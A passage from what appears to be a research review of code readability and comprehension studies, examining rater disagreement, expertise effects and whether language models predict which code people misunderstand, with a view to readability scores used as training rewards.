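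Langhout and Aniche's Java results fit this explanation. Two of their 14 patterns involved bad indentation. In programs without braces, where layout was the most visible clue to what belonged inside a loop or condition, students got 17 of 33 answers wrong with bad indentation and none of 26 wrong with good indentation. In programs with braces, they got two of 33 wrong with bad indentation and none of 24 wrong with good indentation, which isn't a significant difference. Braces may prevent mistakes without saving time, and this experiment mainly counted mistakes.

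So layout that shows the code's structure belongs in the shared core, although the evidence doesn't settle how many spaces to indent. A formatting tool can handle layout, so there is little reason to include it in a training reward.

### Thinking you understand

Langhout and Aniche also showed students two versions of the same program and asked which was more confusing. For the octal number, five of 18 students found the version with `013` more confusing, while eight found the supposedly clearer version, which calls a Java function to convert "13" from base 8, more confusing. Yet in the output test, students got `013` wrong 80% of the time and the function call wrong 45% of the time. `013` looks familiar, so a reader has no reason to slow down.

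The opposite happened with code that multiplies two numbers to check that neither is zero, `(a - 3) * (b - 4) != 0`. Of 42 students, 30 found this more confusing than the plain version, but only four of 28 answers about it were wrong, which wasn't a significantly higher error rate than for the plain version.

Scalabrino and colleagues studied the same gap with more realistic code. Fifty students and 13 professional developers read 50 methods from ten open-source Java projects. Eight or nine people read each method, which produced 444 evaluations. Readers first said whether they had understood the method. Their tested understanding was the number of correct answers they gave to three questions about it.

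*Verifier Warnings Do Not Improve Comprehensibility Prediction* (De Silva, Kellogg and Chaparro, 2026) breaks down 440 of these evaluations. Readers answered all three questions correctly in 77 (17.5%). They claimed to understand the method in 304, but in 89 of those (29%) they answered at most one question correctly. A reviewer who approves a change because it seemed clear could be making the same mistake, though one who knows the project would presumably make it less often than someone seeing a method for the first time.

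Scalabrino and colleagues then checked 121 metrics against these results. The metrics described the code, its documentation and the developers, and included readability scores and standard complexity measures. None of them captured understanding on its own. This is a serious problem for a general score, because those readability scores had predicted average ratings reasonably well.

In 2018, Asher Trockman and colleagues tested whether understanding depends on several metrics at once by reanalysing an earlier release of the data, which covered 46 developers. When they combined metrics in one statistical model, some features of the code's structure and documentation had a small but significant relationship with understanding. A classifier built from such features separated easy methods from hard ones slightly better than chance. These findings softened the original result, and Trockman and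 colleagues thought a useful measure might be possible with more data. Scalabrino and colleagues' combined models also improved on single metrics, but not enough for practical use.

De Silva and colleagues tried adding a new kind of information, false warnings from verifiers. A verifier is a tool that tries to prove a program can't fail in certain ways, such as reading past the end of a list. It sometimes issues a false warning because it can't analyze the program's logic, and a reader may struggle with the same logic. An earlier meta-analysis found a correlation of 0.23 between false warnings and various measures of how hard code was to understand.

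Researchers trained six types of model on features of the code and the reader, with and without the number of warnings from four verifiers. The models predicted five targets, including claimed understanding, the number of correct answers and the ratings that Buse and Weimer collected. Including the number of warnings made no meaningful difference.

Without the warnings, the models were weak. The best average for any type of model and target was a 0.586 chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A correlation of 0.23 can be real and still be too small to help with individual cases, especially when the other features already contain some of the same information.

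### Which test should a score match?

Anyone who wants a score that tracks understanding has to choose a test, and the common tests give conflicting results. *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies* (Arvan, De Silva and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 of them on eight Java methods of about 20 lines each.

Five experienced software engineers ranked the eight methods from easiest to hardest to provide a reference point. They shared their reasons anonymously and revised their rankings over three rounds. At first they all agreed on the order of 13 of the 28 possible pairs, and by the end they agreed on 21. Then 44 undergraduates read the same methods, answered questions about them and rated their difficulty.

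The researchers compared the rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in the opposite order, divided by the total (with an adjustment for ties). Here are some of the results:

| What the researchers measured in students | Correlation with the engineers' ranking |
|---|---|
| Time to predict the output | 0.86 |
| Time to describe what the method does | 0.71 |
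| Rating of how hard the task was | 0.64 |
| Rating of how hard the code was | 0.50 |
| Time spent reading before any questions | 0.50 |
| Time to answer a question about syntax | −0.21 |
| Correct answers to a question about syntax | −0.37 |

If there are no ties, 0.86 means that 26 of the 28 pairs are in the same order, and 0.50 means that 21 are. The syntax questions were about surface details, such as whether a certain name appears in a condition. A student can answer that by scanning for the name, so it isn't surprising that the results had little to do with how hard the method was to understand.

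The study used only eight methods, so the exact figures could easily change, and only the top five of the 14 measures reached statistical significance. The engineers had to describe what each method did before ranking it, but their ranking is still a judgement. The study therefore shows which quick tests on students best match experts' considered opinion, but not whether the experts were right about what other people would misunderstand.

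Measuring how long readers take to predict code's output is still sensible, provided that researchers also record errors, because someone who reads `013` as thirteen will answer quickly but incorrectly.

### What a reward can miss

Suppose a score's correlation with ratings is a, and the ratings' correlation with tested understanding is b. The score's correlation with understanding can then be anywhere between

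ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

Wang and Barr's best average gives a = 0.638. If b were 0.5, the score's correlation with understanding could be anywhere from −0.35 to 0.99. The true value is unlikely to be at either end, but a good match with ratings doesn't guarantee that this correlation is positive. To guarantee that, a² + b² must be greater than 1, which here means b above 0.77.

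This problem would remain even if every reader were identical. If they all found `013` clear but misread it, their ratings would agree completely, and a model trained on those ratings would learn to write `013`. Fitting the score to one reviewer wouldn't help either, because the score would reflect that reviewer's blind spots.

A reward doesn't need ratings for the constructs in the shared core. A program can detect an octal number or a missing brace and subtract from *f*, the readability part of the reward. Such a penalty will sometimes conflict with a project's conventions. For example, Gopstein and colleagues note that the Linux style guide recommends a form of the missing-brace pattern. The penalty also covers only a small part of what makes code hard to understand, and the order loop and its compact version contain none of the six constructs that misled people in both languages.

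For everything else, developers can use tests of understanding to check the score before they train on it. They could take pairs of programs that do the same task but have very different scores, then give each reader one program from each pair and time them as they predict its output. Testing people on every program in a training run would be far too slow, but a few dozen pairs could show whether readers answer faster and more accurately when a program has a higher score.

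## How much do readers disagree about the same code?

Programmers often disagree about how readable the same code is, even when they have similar experience. Buse and Weimer concluded from their study of 120 students that people agree significantly on what readable code looks like, "but not to an overwhelming extent" (quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, 2026). A later survey of working programmers found much less agreement. It is harder to tell how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between readers, which a reader-specific score could capture, and how much comes from readers being inconsistent.

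### Twelve aspects of readability

Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach*, wanted their raters to share an idea of what readability involves. They first interviewed 15 Java developers, showing them three snippets at a time and asking which two were most alike and how the third differed. The interviews produced about 120 contrasts, which three experts sorted into 12 aspects:

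| Aspect | Readable end | Unreadable end | Mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | logically separated | needs refactoring | 30 |
| Style | follows style guides | poorly formatted | 15 |
| Naming | clarifies the code | confusing | 14 |
| Explanation | the right amount | too little or too much | 11 |
| Familiar patterns | basic and known | unfamiliar | 9 |
| Reading flow | top to bottom | eyes jump around | 8 |
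| Actions per line | one | several | 8 |
| Goal | clear | unclear | 7 |
| Length | concise | too long | 7 |
| Nesting | flat | overly nested | 6 |
| Colour balance | even | distracting blocks | 4 |
| Constants | named | unexplained numbers | 3 |

In the main survey, 390 Java programmers judged 120 snippets of up to 50 lines, which ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo had written as solutions to 49 programming puzzles. Each programmer saw an average of seven randomly chosen snippets, scored each one on the 12 aspects, and then answered yes or no to whether it was readable.

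Despite this preparation, their agreement was only 0.14 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.04 among beginners, 0.10 among intermediate developers and 0.16 among advanced ones.

Only the advanced developers agreed with each other more than the whole group did, and only slightly. If experience caused most of the disagreement, people with similar experience should have agreed much more. The beginners' figure is unreliable, because only 36 people called themselves beginners and each judged seven snippets, so only about two of them judged any given snippet.

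ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo is now a very old model, and short puzzle solutions are unlike most project code. Programmers might agree more, or less, about the code that current models write.

### What does an agreement of 0.14 mean?

The measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is how much raters of the same item disagree. Dₑ is how much they would disagree if someone shuffled all the ratings among the items at random.

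Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives an example in which two people, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six. That is barely better than chance. Because 14 of their 20 labels are 0, two labels picked at random would differ about 44% of the time, and Meg and Owen differ 40% of the time. Krippendorff's α is therefore 1 − 0.40/0.442 ≈ 0.095.

Alpha is hard to interpret when most answers are the same. Gwet (2015) explains in *On Krippendorff's Alpha Coefficient* that a high rate of actual agreement can produce a low coefficient if chance alone would produce a lot of agreement. The survey had this problem to some extent, because most raters called 93 snippets readable and 16 unreadable, with no clear majority on the other 11. If, for example, 70% of all answers were "readable", two random answers would match 58% of the time, and an alpha of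 0.14 would mean that two people judging the same snippet agreed about 64% of the time.

The yes-or-no question also makes differences in strictness look like disagreement. If two developers would rank all 120 snippets in the same order, but one calls only the top third readable and the other accepts the top two-thirds, they would give opposite answers about 40 snippets even though they agree about which code is clearer.

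Alpha also depends on how much the snippets differ in readability. If they were all equally readable, alpha would be about 0 even among readers with identical taste, because there would be no real differences to agree on. The snippets in this survey were all short, working programs from the same model, so they probably differed less than code in general.

### Ten colleagues

In *Assessing Consensus of Developers' Views on Code Readability*, Sergeyuk, Lvova and colleagues (2024) had ten Java developers at JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, rate the same 30 AI-written snippets on five-point scales. All ten had worked on the same codebase. This time the agreement coefficient was 0.78.

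Sergeyuk and colleagues suggest that the increase came from the developers' shared background, or that the many missing ratings in the larger survey had lowered its result. The developers' experience ranged from a year or two to more than ten years, so if their background did matter, the shared codebase is a more likely cause than similar seniority.

However, 0.78 and 0.14 may not measure the same thing. The new figure is an intraclass correlation, which can describe either how reliable one person's rating is or how reliable the average of all the raters is. Sergeyuk and colleagues don't specify which they calculated. If 0.78 is for the average of ten people, the figure for one person is

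0.78 / (10 − 9 × 0.78) ≈ 0.26

That is still above 0.14, but the gap is far smaller, and some of it could come from the change from a yes-or-no question to a five-point scale. So this is weak evidence that working on the same code makes people's judgements more alike. A better test would have included ten developers from ten different companies, rating the same snippets on the same scales.

The colleagues agreed most about structure (0.81) and nesting (0.80). They agreed less about whether the code used familiar patterns (0.53), which makes sense because familiarity depends on what a person has seen before. They didn't agree at all about colour balance (−0.03), probably because the question was unclear.

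### Predicting one person's ratings

If readers differ this much, a readability score that ignores the reader will often be wrong for a particular person. Vitale and colleagues measured how often, using Buse and Weimer's ratings and those that Scalabrino and colleagues collected from nine people. They labeled ratings of 1 or 2 "unreadable", 3 "neutral" and 4 or 5 "readable", then tried to predict each person's labels.

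They scored the predictions with F1, which combines precision and recall. For the "unreadable" label, precision is the percentage of snippets the predictor labeled unreadable that the person also labeled unreadable. Recall is the percentage of the person's unreadable snippets that the predictor also labeled unreadable.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 1 for perfect predictions. Vitale and colleagues calculated it for each of the three labels and each person, then took the average.

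They also worked out how well an ideal general score would do. This imaginary predictor already knows how people rated every snippet and always gives the most common label. A real score has to guess that label from the code. Here are the average F1 results:

| Predictor | Scalabrino's ratings | Buse and Weimer's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Most common label | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Scalabrino's model, retrained | 0.39 | 0.30 |
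| GPT-4o, shown only the snippet | 0.35 | 0.26 |

Always predicting the most common label for each piece of code matched 64% of the individual labels in one dataset and 47% in the other, and no predictor that ignores the reader could match more. Better features or a stronger language model can therefore close only part of the gap between a general score and an individual reader's judgment. F1 isn't capped in quite the same way, since a predictor can raise its average F1 by choosing the rarer labels more often.

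Vitale and colleagues then tried to personalise the predictions by showing GPT-4o three of the person's ratings and asking it to predict the rest. They compared three ways of choosing the examples: the snippets that other people disagreed about most, the most disputed snippet for each of the three labels, and random snippets.

None of the three beat the retrained general model. On Scalabrino's ratings, all three had an average F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.39 for the general model. On Buse and Weimer's ratings, they had 0.34 or 0.35, compared with 0.37. GPT-4o was especially bad at identifying code that people would find hard to read. Given the most disputed snippets as examples, it identified only 19% of the code that Buse and Weimer's students had called unreadable, while the general model identified 54%.

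The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the general model had learned from other people's ratings and GPT-4o hadn't. GPT-4o did better with the three examples than without them, rising from 0.35 to 0.38 on one dataset and from 0.26 to about 0.35 on the other. Some of the larger gain probably came from a change in the test snippets, since the general model's result also rose, from 0.30 to 0.37. Three ratings may also be enough to show that someone is strict but not what kind of code they like. Vitale and colleagues suggest training a language model on many people's ratings first, then adding the personal examples.

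To find out why personalisation had failed, they also checked whether people's ratings were consistent. They drew 384 random pairs of snippets from each dataset, with both snippets in a pair rated by the same person. Two of the researchers judged whether anything in the code could explain the two ratings, even if that implied a preference they found odd, and a third settled disagreements. They found no explanation for 121 pairs from Buse and Weimer's data (32%) and 90 from Scalabrino's (23%).

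These percentages only roughly measure how inconsistent people are. In the published example, a student rated one snippet neutral and a very similar one readable, which may only mean the student was hesitating between a 3 and a 4. The judges could also have missed a real reason for the different ratings. But they would have accepted a careless click as consistent whenever the two snippets differed in some visible way.

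### Four sources of variation

A rating can be split into parts:

rating = m + q(v) + a(r) + g(v, r) + e

Here m is the overall average. The snippet's part, q(v), is how readable people in general find it. The rater's severity, a(r), is how strict or generous that person is with every snippet. The rater's particular taste, g(v, r), is a lasting like or dislike of this kind of code, such as a fondness for one-line expressions. Noise, e, is whatever would change if the same person rated the same snippet again, because of tiredness, a misclick or a different mood.

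Researchers who study first impressions divide ratings in much the same way. *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* doesn't count severity as a real difference of opinion, because some people just use the scale differently. Arvan and colleagues cite evidence of the same problem with absolute ratings, so they define how understandable code is by comparing snippets, which removes severity.

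Of the four sources, only taste can cause a lasting reversal, because noise changes a person's ranking only until they look again.

Suppose the snippet accounts for 30% of the variance in individual ratings, and severity, taste and noise make up the other 70%. The reliability of a rating is the share of its variance that comes from the snippet, so a single rating has a reliability of 0.30. If n randomly chosen people rate each snippet, averaging divides the other 70% by n:

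reliability = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70/n)

| Ratings averaged | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 |
| 9 | 0.79 |
| 120 | 0.98 |

Suppose 30% of the variation in one person's ratings reflects the snippets' general readability. Two separate groups of 120 raters would still produce almost the same averages. One person's ratings would correlate with the long-run average at √0.30 ≈ 0.55, which is what Buse and Weimer found for their students. Even if a single answer had a reliability of 0.14, the average of 23 answers per snippet, roughly the number in the large JetBrains survey, would have a reliability of 0.79.

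People also disagree about the beauty of pictures, even when group averages agree closely. In *Intense Beauty Requires Intense Pleasure*, the average beauty ratings from two halves of the participants correlated at 0.976, but one participant's ratings correlated with another's at only about 0.40.

### Taste or noise?

The 30% figure doesn't show whether readers really want different code. Here are two imaginary groups, with each source given as a percentage of the variance:

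| | Settled readers | Erratic readers |
|---|---|---|
| Snippet | 30 | 30 |
| Severity | 10 | 10 |
| Taste | 50 | 10 |
| Noise | 10 | 50 |
| Correlation between two people's ratings | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Correlation between one person's ratings on two occasions | 0.89 | 0.44 |

Severity doesn't affect the correlations, because it raises or lowers all of a person's ratings together. The ratings of two settled readers therefore correlate at 30/90 ≈ 0.33, as do those of two erratic readers. But a settled reader's taste stays the same between occasions, so two sets of ratings from the same settled reader correlate at (30 + 50)/90 ≈ 0.89.

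A reader-specific score could improve on a general one much more for settled readers than for erratic ones. A perfect general score would correlate with one person's ratings at 0.58 in either group. A perfect reader-specific score would reach 0.94 with settled readers but only 0.67 with erratic ones. If each part of the ratings followed a bell curve, two settled readers would have lasting opposite preferences on about 38% of random snippet pairs, compared with 23% for two erratic readers.

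In Buse and Weimer's data and Scalabrino's, each person rated each snippet once. Each rating combines the reader's taste with noise, so disagreement caused by different tastes looks the same as disagreement caused by noise. Recruiting more raters wouldn't separate the two, since each new person adds both a new taste and new noise. Having the same person rate a snippet again would help, because their taste stays the same while the noise changes.

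A personalised model can detect some of a developer's preferences without repeated ratings, such as a tendency to give low marks to every dense one-liner. But when a model finds no pattern, as in Vitale and colleagues' experiment, the unexplained differences in ratings could be noise or preferences too subtle to detect from three examples.

Low agreement therefore doesn't prove that readability is relative. If taste accounted for none of the variance and noise for 60%, two people's ratings would still correlate at 0.33, and a general score would be right for everyone. Opinions can also shift. The five engineers in Arvan and colleagues' study agreed on more pairs after seeing one another's reasons. Either some of their early disagreement wasn't settled taste, or some of them gave way to the group.

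Low agreement can reflect lasting differences in taste rather than carelessness. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018) had people rate the same 200 photographs twice, which let them separate taste from noise. For trustworthiness and dominance, lasting personal taste explained about as much of the variation as shared taste did. In the research on beautiful pictures, personal taste accounted for 58% of the variance in repeated ratings and shared taste for only 19%. Code has a practical purpose, so its readers may share more preferences than people looking at pictures do, but only repeated ratings of code could show that.

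Collecting repeat answers from the same readers wouldn't be difficult. *Psychometrics in Behavioral Software Engineering* (2020) describes the standard method of asking the same people the same questions twice within a short time and correlating their answers. This works less well for tests of understanding, because someone who has already worked out a program's output may remember it. Researchers can instead write two sets of different but equally hard programs and give everyone both.

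*Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) had 73 experts compare 2,944 pairs of Python solutions, with three experts judging each pair on a scale from 0 to 5. The solutions in each pair did the same task but differed in, for example, how many comments they had or how many functions they were split into. Language models couldn't easily replace the experts, because most of the 13 tested were swayed by which solution came first.

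One pair consisted of two versions of a short program for Fibonacci numbers, one with few comments and one with many. One expert strongly preferred the version with many comments, and the other two preferred the one with few. This disagreement would reflect a real difference in preference if all three made the same choices a month later, but it would be mostly noise if they often changed their choices.

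## Does experience change which version of a program is easier to read?

Experience would be a problem for a general readability score if novices did better with one version of a program and experts with another. There is little direct evidence of this, but the best-known experiments show that experts' performance drops more than novices' when code breaks the usual conventions.

### Plans and rules of discourse

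In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that expert programmers rely on programming plans and rules of discourse. A programming plan is a standard fragment of code for a common task. For example, the plan for a running total is to start a variable at zero, go through the values and add each one to it. Rules of discourse are conventions for putting plans together, such as giving a variable a name that reflects what it does.

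One of their pairs of programs capped prison sentences at a maximum. In Python, the conventional version would look like this:

```python
if sentence > max_sentence:
    sentence = max_sentence
```

The other version used `while` where `if` would do:

```python
while sentence > max_sentence:
    sentence = max_sentence
```

Both fragments do the same thing, because the first pass through the loop makes its condition false. But programmers normally write `while` when something may happen several times, so an experienced reader may look for a repetition that isn't there.

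Soloway and Ehrlich removed a line from each program and asked novices and experts to fill in the code that best completed it, which someone who recognises the program's plan can work out. Overall, the experts got 61% of the blanks right and the novices 48%. The experts did better than the novices on programs that followed programming conventions, but not on programs that broke them. In a second experiment, experts saw a program three times and tried to write it out from memory. As predicted, they recalled the key lines sooner when the program followed the conventions.

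Soloway, Ehrlich and Gold (1983), in *Reading A Program Is Like Reading A Story (Well, Almost)*, had already found a large effect with a single pair of programs. Both programs read numbers until they reach 99999, then print the average of the numbers before it. The conventional version starts its total at 0 and skips the 99999. The unconventional version adds the 99999, so it starts the total at −99999 to compensate. Each program was missing the line that sets the starting value of the count, which should be 0 in the conventional version and −1 in the other.

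Of the 47 people who saw the conventional version, 37 (79%) got the line right, taking a little over two minutes on average. Only three of the 44 who saw the other version (7%) got it right, and they took an average of four minutes.

Standard complexity measures rated the unconventional program as easier because it was shorter, had less nesting and had a lower Halstead volume, which is one of the three numbers in Posnett's readability formula. The program was hard because it looked almost like code the readers had seen many times, and the measures don't capture that resemblance.

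The task partly explains the size of the effect. Programmers start most counts at 0, so a reader could complete the conventional version out of habit without understanding the rest. The "advanced" programmers in this experiment were students who had taken at least two semesters of programming, so they had much less experience than senior developers.

### When experts are slower than novices

In *Tacit Programming Knowledge*, Soloway and Ehrlich (1982) timed novices and more experienced programmers. Their program, which had a line missing, printed ten square roots and made N positive if it was negative. The missing line should read a new N from the user, because the program would otherwise have little reason to check for negative numbers. A second version set N to 0 before the loop, which misleadingly suggested that the program calculated N itself.

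The clue misled some of the novices, who supplied the right kind of line significantly less often when it was present. The experienced programmers supplied it about as often in both versions, but the misleading clue slowed them down. They were faster than the novices on the plain version but slower on the misleading one. The novices took about the same time on both.

Both the experienced programmers and the novices did better with the plain version. The experienced programmers were faster with it, and the novices were more accurate with it and no slower. A readability score has to rank the versions, and that ranking is the same for both groups, even though the results show a crossover between the groups.

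If s(v, r) is again how easy reader r finds version v, the advantage of version A over version B for that reader is

g(r) = s(A, r) − s(B, r)

The 1984 experiment found a significant interaction between experience and version, which means that the difference between the two versions was not the same for experts and novices. A reversal would require one version to be easier for experts and the other to be easier for novices. In these experiments, the conventional version had a large advantage for experts and a small one, or none, for novices.

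Even if experience changes only how much each feature slows a reader, it can reverse which version is easier to read when the versions differ in more than one way. Suppose that a few extra lines slow every reader by 3 seconds, and that a broken rule slows an expert by 10 seconds and a novice by 1. If a short version breaks a rule and a longer one doesn't, the expert reads the longer version 7 seconds faster, and the novice reads the short one 2 seconds faster.

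One of the two averaging programs from 1983 was shorter but unconventional. Soloway and colleagues gave both only to advanced programmers, so the experiment can't show whether beginners would have found the shorter one easier.

### Which experts?

Later researchers doubted the assumption that plans are independent of the programming language. In 1988 David Gilmore and Thomas Green showed that some languages make certain kinds of information easier to extract than others. They argued that the parts of a Pascal program are easier to tell apart than those of a BASIC program because Pascal has a richer set of keywords. In 1990 Rachel Bellamy and Gilmore concluded that a programmer's plans depend on their strategy, which in turn depends on the language, teaching and tools they learned with.

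If experts' expectations come from the code they have read, two experts with different backgrounds could expect different things from the same program. Reversals, where each reader finds a different version easier, might then be more common between two experts than between an expert and a novice, who may have no firm expectations for the code to violate. Knowing what code a reviewer has read would be more useful than knowing that the reviewer has 15 years of experience.

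Novices also differ from one another. In 1988 Nancy Cooke and Roger Schvaneveldt asked people at four levels of experience to rate how closely 16 programming concepts were related. People who had never programmed agreed with one another quite well, apparently because they relied on the everyday meanings of the words. Agreement was lower among novices and rose with experience. Cooke and Schvaneveldt suggested that different courses and textbooks had given the novices different ideas. A reward designed for "the novice reader" could therefore suit students from one course better than students from another.

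### Reading order

Rong, Yadavally and colleagues argue in *On Behavioral Alignment of Model-Code and Human-Code Understandability via Behavioral Proxies* (2026) that understandability is relational, meaning that it comes from the interaction between a reader and the code. They cite eye-tracking research in support. In 1990 Martha Crosby and Jan Stelovsky found that novices read code line by line, much like ordinary text, while experts scanned it and concentrated on the important parts. In 2015 Teresa Busjahn and colleagues also found that experts' gaze was less linear than novices'. Robin Jeffries had similarly reported in 1982 that experts read a program in the order the computer would run it, while novices tended to start at the top and work down.

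These studies show that experience changes how people read code, but not that it changes which version is easiest to read, because an expert may simply know where to look in any version. They do suggest looking for such a change in code that uses helper functions. A call to a helper function sends the reader to another part of the code, which might bother someone who reads from top to bottom more than someone used to jumping around.

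### Moving code into its own method

Developers often tidy code by moving a few lines from a long block into a separate method whose name explains their purpose. This is called extracting a method, and putting the lines back is called inlining. The name is meant to be a beacon, a clue that lets the reader understand what the code does without studying it.

da Costa, Gheyi and colleagues (2026), in *Refactoring for Novices in Java*, tested this with 32 novices. Each worked out the output of eight short programs, four with an extracted method and four with the same code inlined, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked.

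Extracting code into a method helped novices with the more involved tasks, such as calculating a factorial or finding the highest grade in a list. On two tasks, it reduced the time they spent on the affected lines by 70% to 79%. It hindered them on simple tasks, such as finding the area of a square, where it replaced `side * side` with a call to `calculateSquareArea(side)`. On three tasks, time on the affected lines rose by 108% to 167%, and the number of backward eye movements at least doubled. Even with clear method names, the novices kept moving back and forth between the call and the method.

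The percentages make the practical difference look somewhat larger than it is. They cover only the lines that the change affected, where extraction gave readers more text to look at. The inlined square calculation also takes only a moment to read, so even a small delay is a large percentage.

The readers here were all novices, but the best version still changed from task to task. A general score can account for that, because the amount of logic inside a method is visible in the code. For example, the score could rise when a programmer extracts a factorial calculation and fall when they extract a single multiplication. Zid and colleagues similarly found that the safer choice between comprehensions and loops depended on how complex the code was.

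Experts might trust the name `calculateSquareArea` and read on, so the extracted version would take them almost no extra effort. They might also check the method, as the novices did, and be annoyed to find only one multiplication. Until someone gives experts the same eight programs, the experiment can't show that experience reverses which version is easier to read.

da Costa and colleagues also surveyed another 58 novices about the two styles. Many preferred the extracted versions, saying that they were more readable and easier to reuse, but these preferences didn't always match how the novices in the experiment had performed.

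### What students and professionals prefer

Dorn split raters by experience into a group of 1,091 people with at least five years in industry and a group of 786 who had studied programming but had less than a year in industry. Dorn then fitted a separate readability model to each group's ratings and compared the features that each model kept.

| | Students | Industry developers |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept | 10 | 4 |
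| Long lines | lower ratings | lower ratings |
| More whitespace | not in the model | lower ratings |
| More arithmetic | lower ratings | not in the model |
| More written-out numbers | higher ratings | not in the model |
| Comments | mixed | higher ratings when they fill more of the screen |

Both groups disliked long lines. The whitespace result is surprising because blank lines raised students' ratings in Buse and Weimer's study. But whitespace also includes indentation, and deeply nested code has a lot of it.

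Experience is most likely to reverse which version is easier to read when the versions differ in their comments. The industry developers gave higher ratings to code with more comments on the screen. The students gave higher ratings to code with more keywords relative to comments, which suggests that they liked comments less. However, another feature in the students' model suggests the opposite, so the evidence is weak.

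The groups could have the same tastes even though their lists of features differ. Dorn's method picks a few features from a large set, in which many features measure overlapping things. A small change in the ratings can make the method pick a similar feature instead, even if the ranking of the code hardly changes.

A more informative analysis would compare the two groups' average ratings of the same code and look for pairs of samples that they rank in opposite orders. The survey collected about 60 ratings per sample from the industry developers and 44 from the students, enough for fairly stable averages. Dorn also published the raw data, so anyone could run this comparison without recruiting new raters.

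### Familiar languages and subjects

Dorn also tested whether familiarity with a language changes which code people prefer. For Java, the model fitted to ratings from people with at least a year of Java experience used most of the same features as the model for all raters, plus several related to regular patterns. For Python, the number of identifiers and the English words inside them mattered in both models, but the other features were less consistent between the two.

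This comparison probably understates the effect of familiarity, because the full group included the experienced raters, who supplied 49% of the Java ratings and 43% of the Python ratings. Comparing experienced raters with people who had never used the language would have been a stricter test.

There is even less evidence about particular idioms, the habitual ways of doing something in a language. Someone who writes list comprehensions every day may well read them faster than loops, but the experiment that found comprehensions slower to read tested only undergraduates. Researchers could test this by giving the same pairs of loops and comprehensions to people who write comprehensions daily and to people who know Python but rarely write them.

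Knowledge of the subject matter should affect reading too. In 1983 Ruven Brooks described understanding a program as building a mental model from what the reader already knows and from cues in the code called beacons. In 2002 Václav Rajlich and Norman Wilde argued that developers understand code by connecting it to concepts from its subject area. An accountant who sees a variable called `accrued_interest` knows what it should contain, while another programmer may need a comment. If that comment only gets in the accountant's way, the two readers need different versions. This is plausible, but these theories don't establish how often it happens or how much time either reader loses.

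### Do AI models find the same code hard?

If AI models had trouble with the same code as a particular group of readers, developers could use the models to stand in for that group. Rong and colleagues report that models align most closely with professional developers and less closely with students.

They reused Scalabrino and colleagues' comprehension tests and counted a method as understood if people got at least half the questions about it right. They then tested nine models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all of which are now old. They judged each model's understanding in four ways:

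- The model answered the same multiple-choice questions as the human readers.
- The model summarised the method 50 times, and the researchers measured how similar the summaries were.
- The researchers compared the model's summaries with one from a stronger model, such as GPT-5.
- A stronger model judged whether the summaries were correct.

Each of these labeled understanding of every method as "high" or "low". Rong and colleagues treated the labels as predictions of whether people had understood the method, and scored them with F1.

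The F1 results rise steadily with experience, but so would those of a predictor that ignores the code. Suppose people understood a share p of the methods, and a predictor calls every method understandable. It finds all the understood ones, so its recall is 1. A share p of its predictions are right, so its precision is p. Therefore

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

With professionals who understood 76 methods out of 100, this gives 1.52/1.76 ≈ 0.864. With undergraduates who understood 42 out of 100, it gives 0.84/1.42 ≈ 0.592. When Rong and colleagues compared summaries with a stronger model's, seven of the nine models had exactly these results:

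| Readers | F1 for seven models | Share understood that would give this F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | 0.592 | 0.42 |
| Master's students | 0.654 | 0.49 |
| PhD students | 0.769 | 0.62 |
| Professionals | 0.864 | 0.76 |

Seven different models are unlikely to match four groups of people to exactly the same degree unless they all give nearly the same answer every time. The results for all readers together support this explanation, since five of the seven models had a recall of 100% and the other two had 95% and 98%. The procedure also made this outcome likely, because Rong and colleagues set the similarity cut-off so that at least 90% of the methods would pass during calibration.

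F1 therefore rose mostly because professionals understood more of the methods. The rise isn't evidence that the methods the models rate as hard are the ones professionals find hard.

AUC is the chance that a predictor ranks a random method that people understood above a random one they didn't. It is a better measure here because a predictor that calls every method understandable scores only 0.5. With the same summary comparison, AUC stayed near 0.5 for undergraduates and master's students and showed no clear pattern for PhD students. For professionals, the models' best results ranged from 0.586 to 0.706. The models also separated the methods better for professionals under two of the other ways of judging understanding, with one model reaching 0.743.

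That gives the claim some support, but there are good reasons for caution. Each figure is a model's highest result over a range of cut-offs, which favours lucky results. The published percentages also imply only 50 cases for professionals, 38 understood and 12 not. With so few, a predictor with no skill would score at least 0.1 above or below 0.5 about 30% of the time. The second-highest result in the summary comparison, 0.678, also came from StarCoder2, which did very badly at answering the comprehension questions itself.

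Rong and colleagues suggest that models align with professionals because they learned from code and discussions that professionals wrote. But professionals' answers may simply be easier to predict. Someone who guesses on three four-option questions gets at least two right about 16% of the time. If students guessed more often, their results would be noisier and harder to predict from any measure of difficulty.

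The methods in this dataset do different things, so even a strong AUC for professionals wouldn't show that experience reverses the ranking of two versions of the same program. Calling understandability relational is reasonable if it means that some readers understand more than others, but that is compatible with a general score.

Rong and colleagues also assigned the models roles, with prompts such as "You are a bachelor's student", but this didn't reliably help. GPT-3.5's answers matched undergraduates somewhat better when it was told to be one, with F1 rising from 0.636 to 0.697. But when it was told to be a senior software engineer, its match with professionals fell from 0.867 to 0.719. Fifteen of Qwen3-14B's 16 results didn't change. Many of these figures have the same weakness as before, because a model that still labels nearly everything understandable will keep the same F1 whatever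 role it is given.

Newer models may be better at imitating beginners, but developers would have to check the models' predictions against real beginners' answers before using those predictions in a reward. Otherwise, a model imitating a beginner reviewer could approve code that real beginners misread.

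## How much does clarity depend on a project's own conventions?

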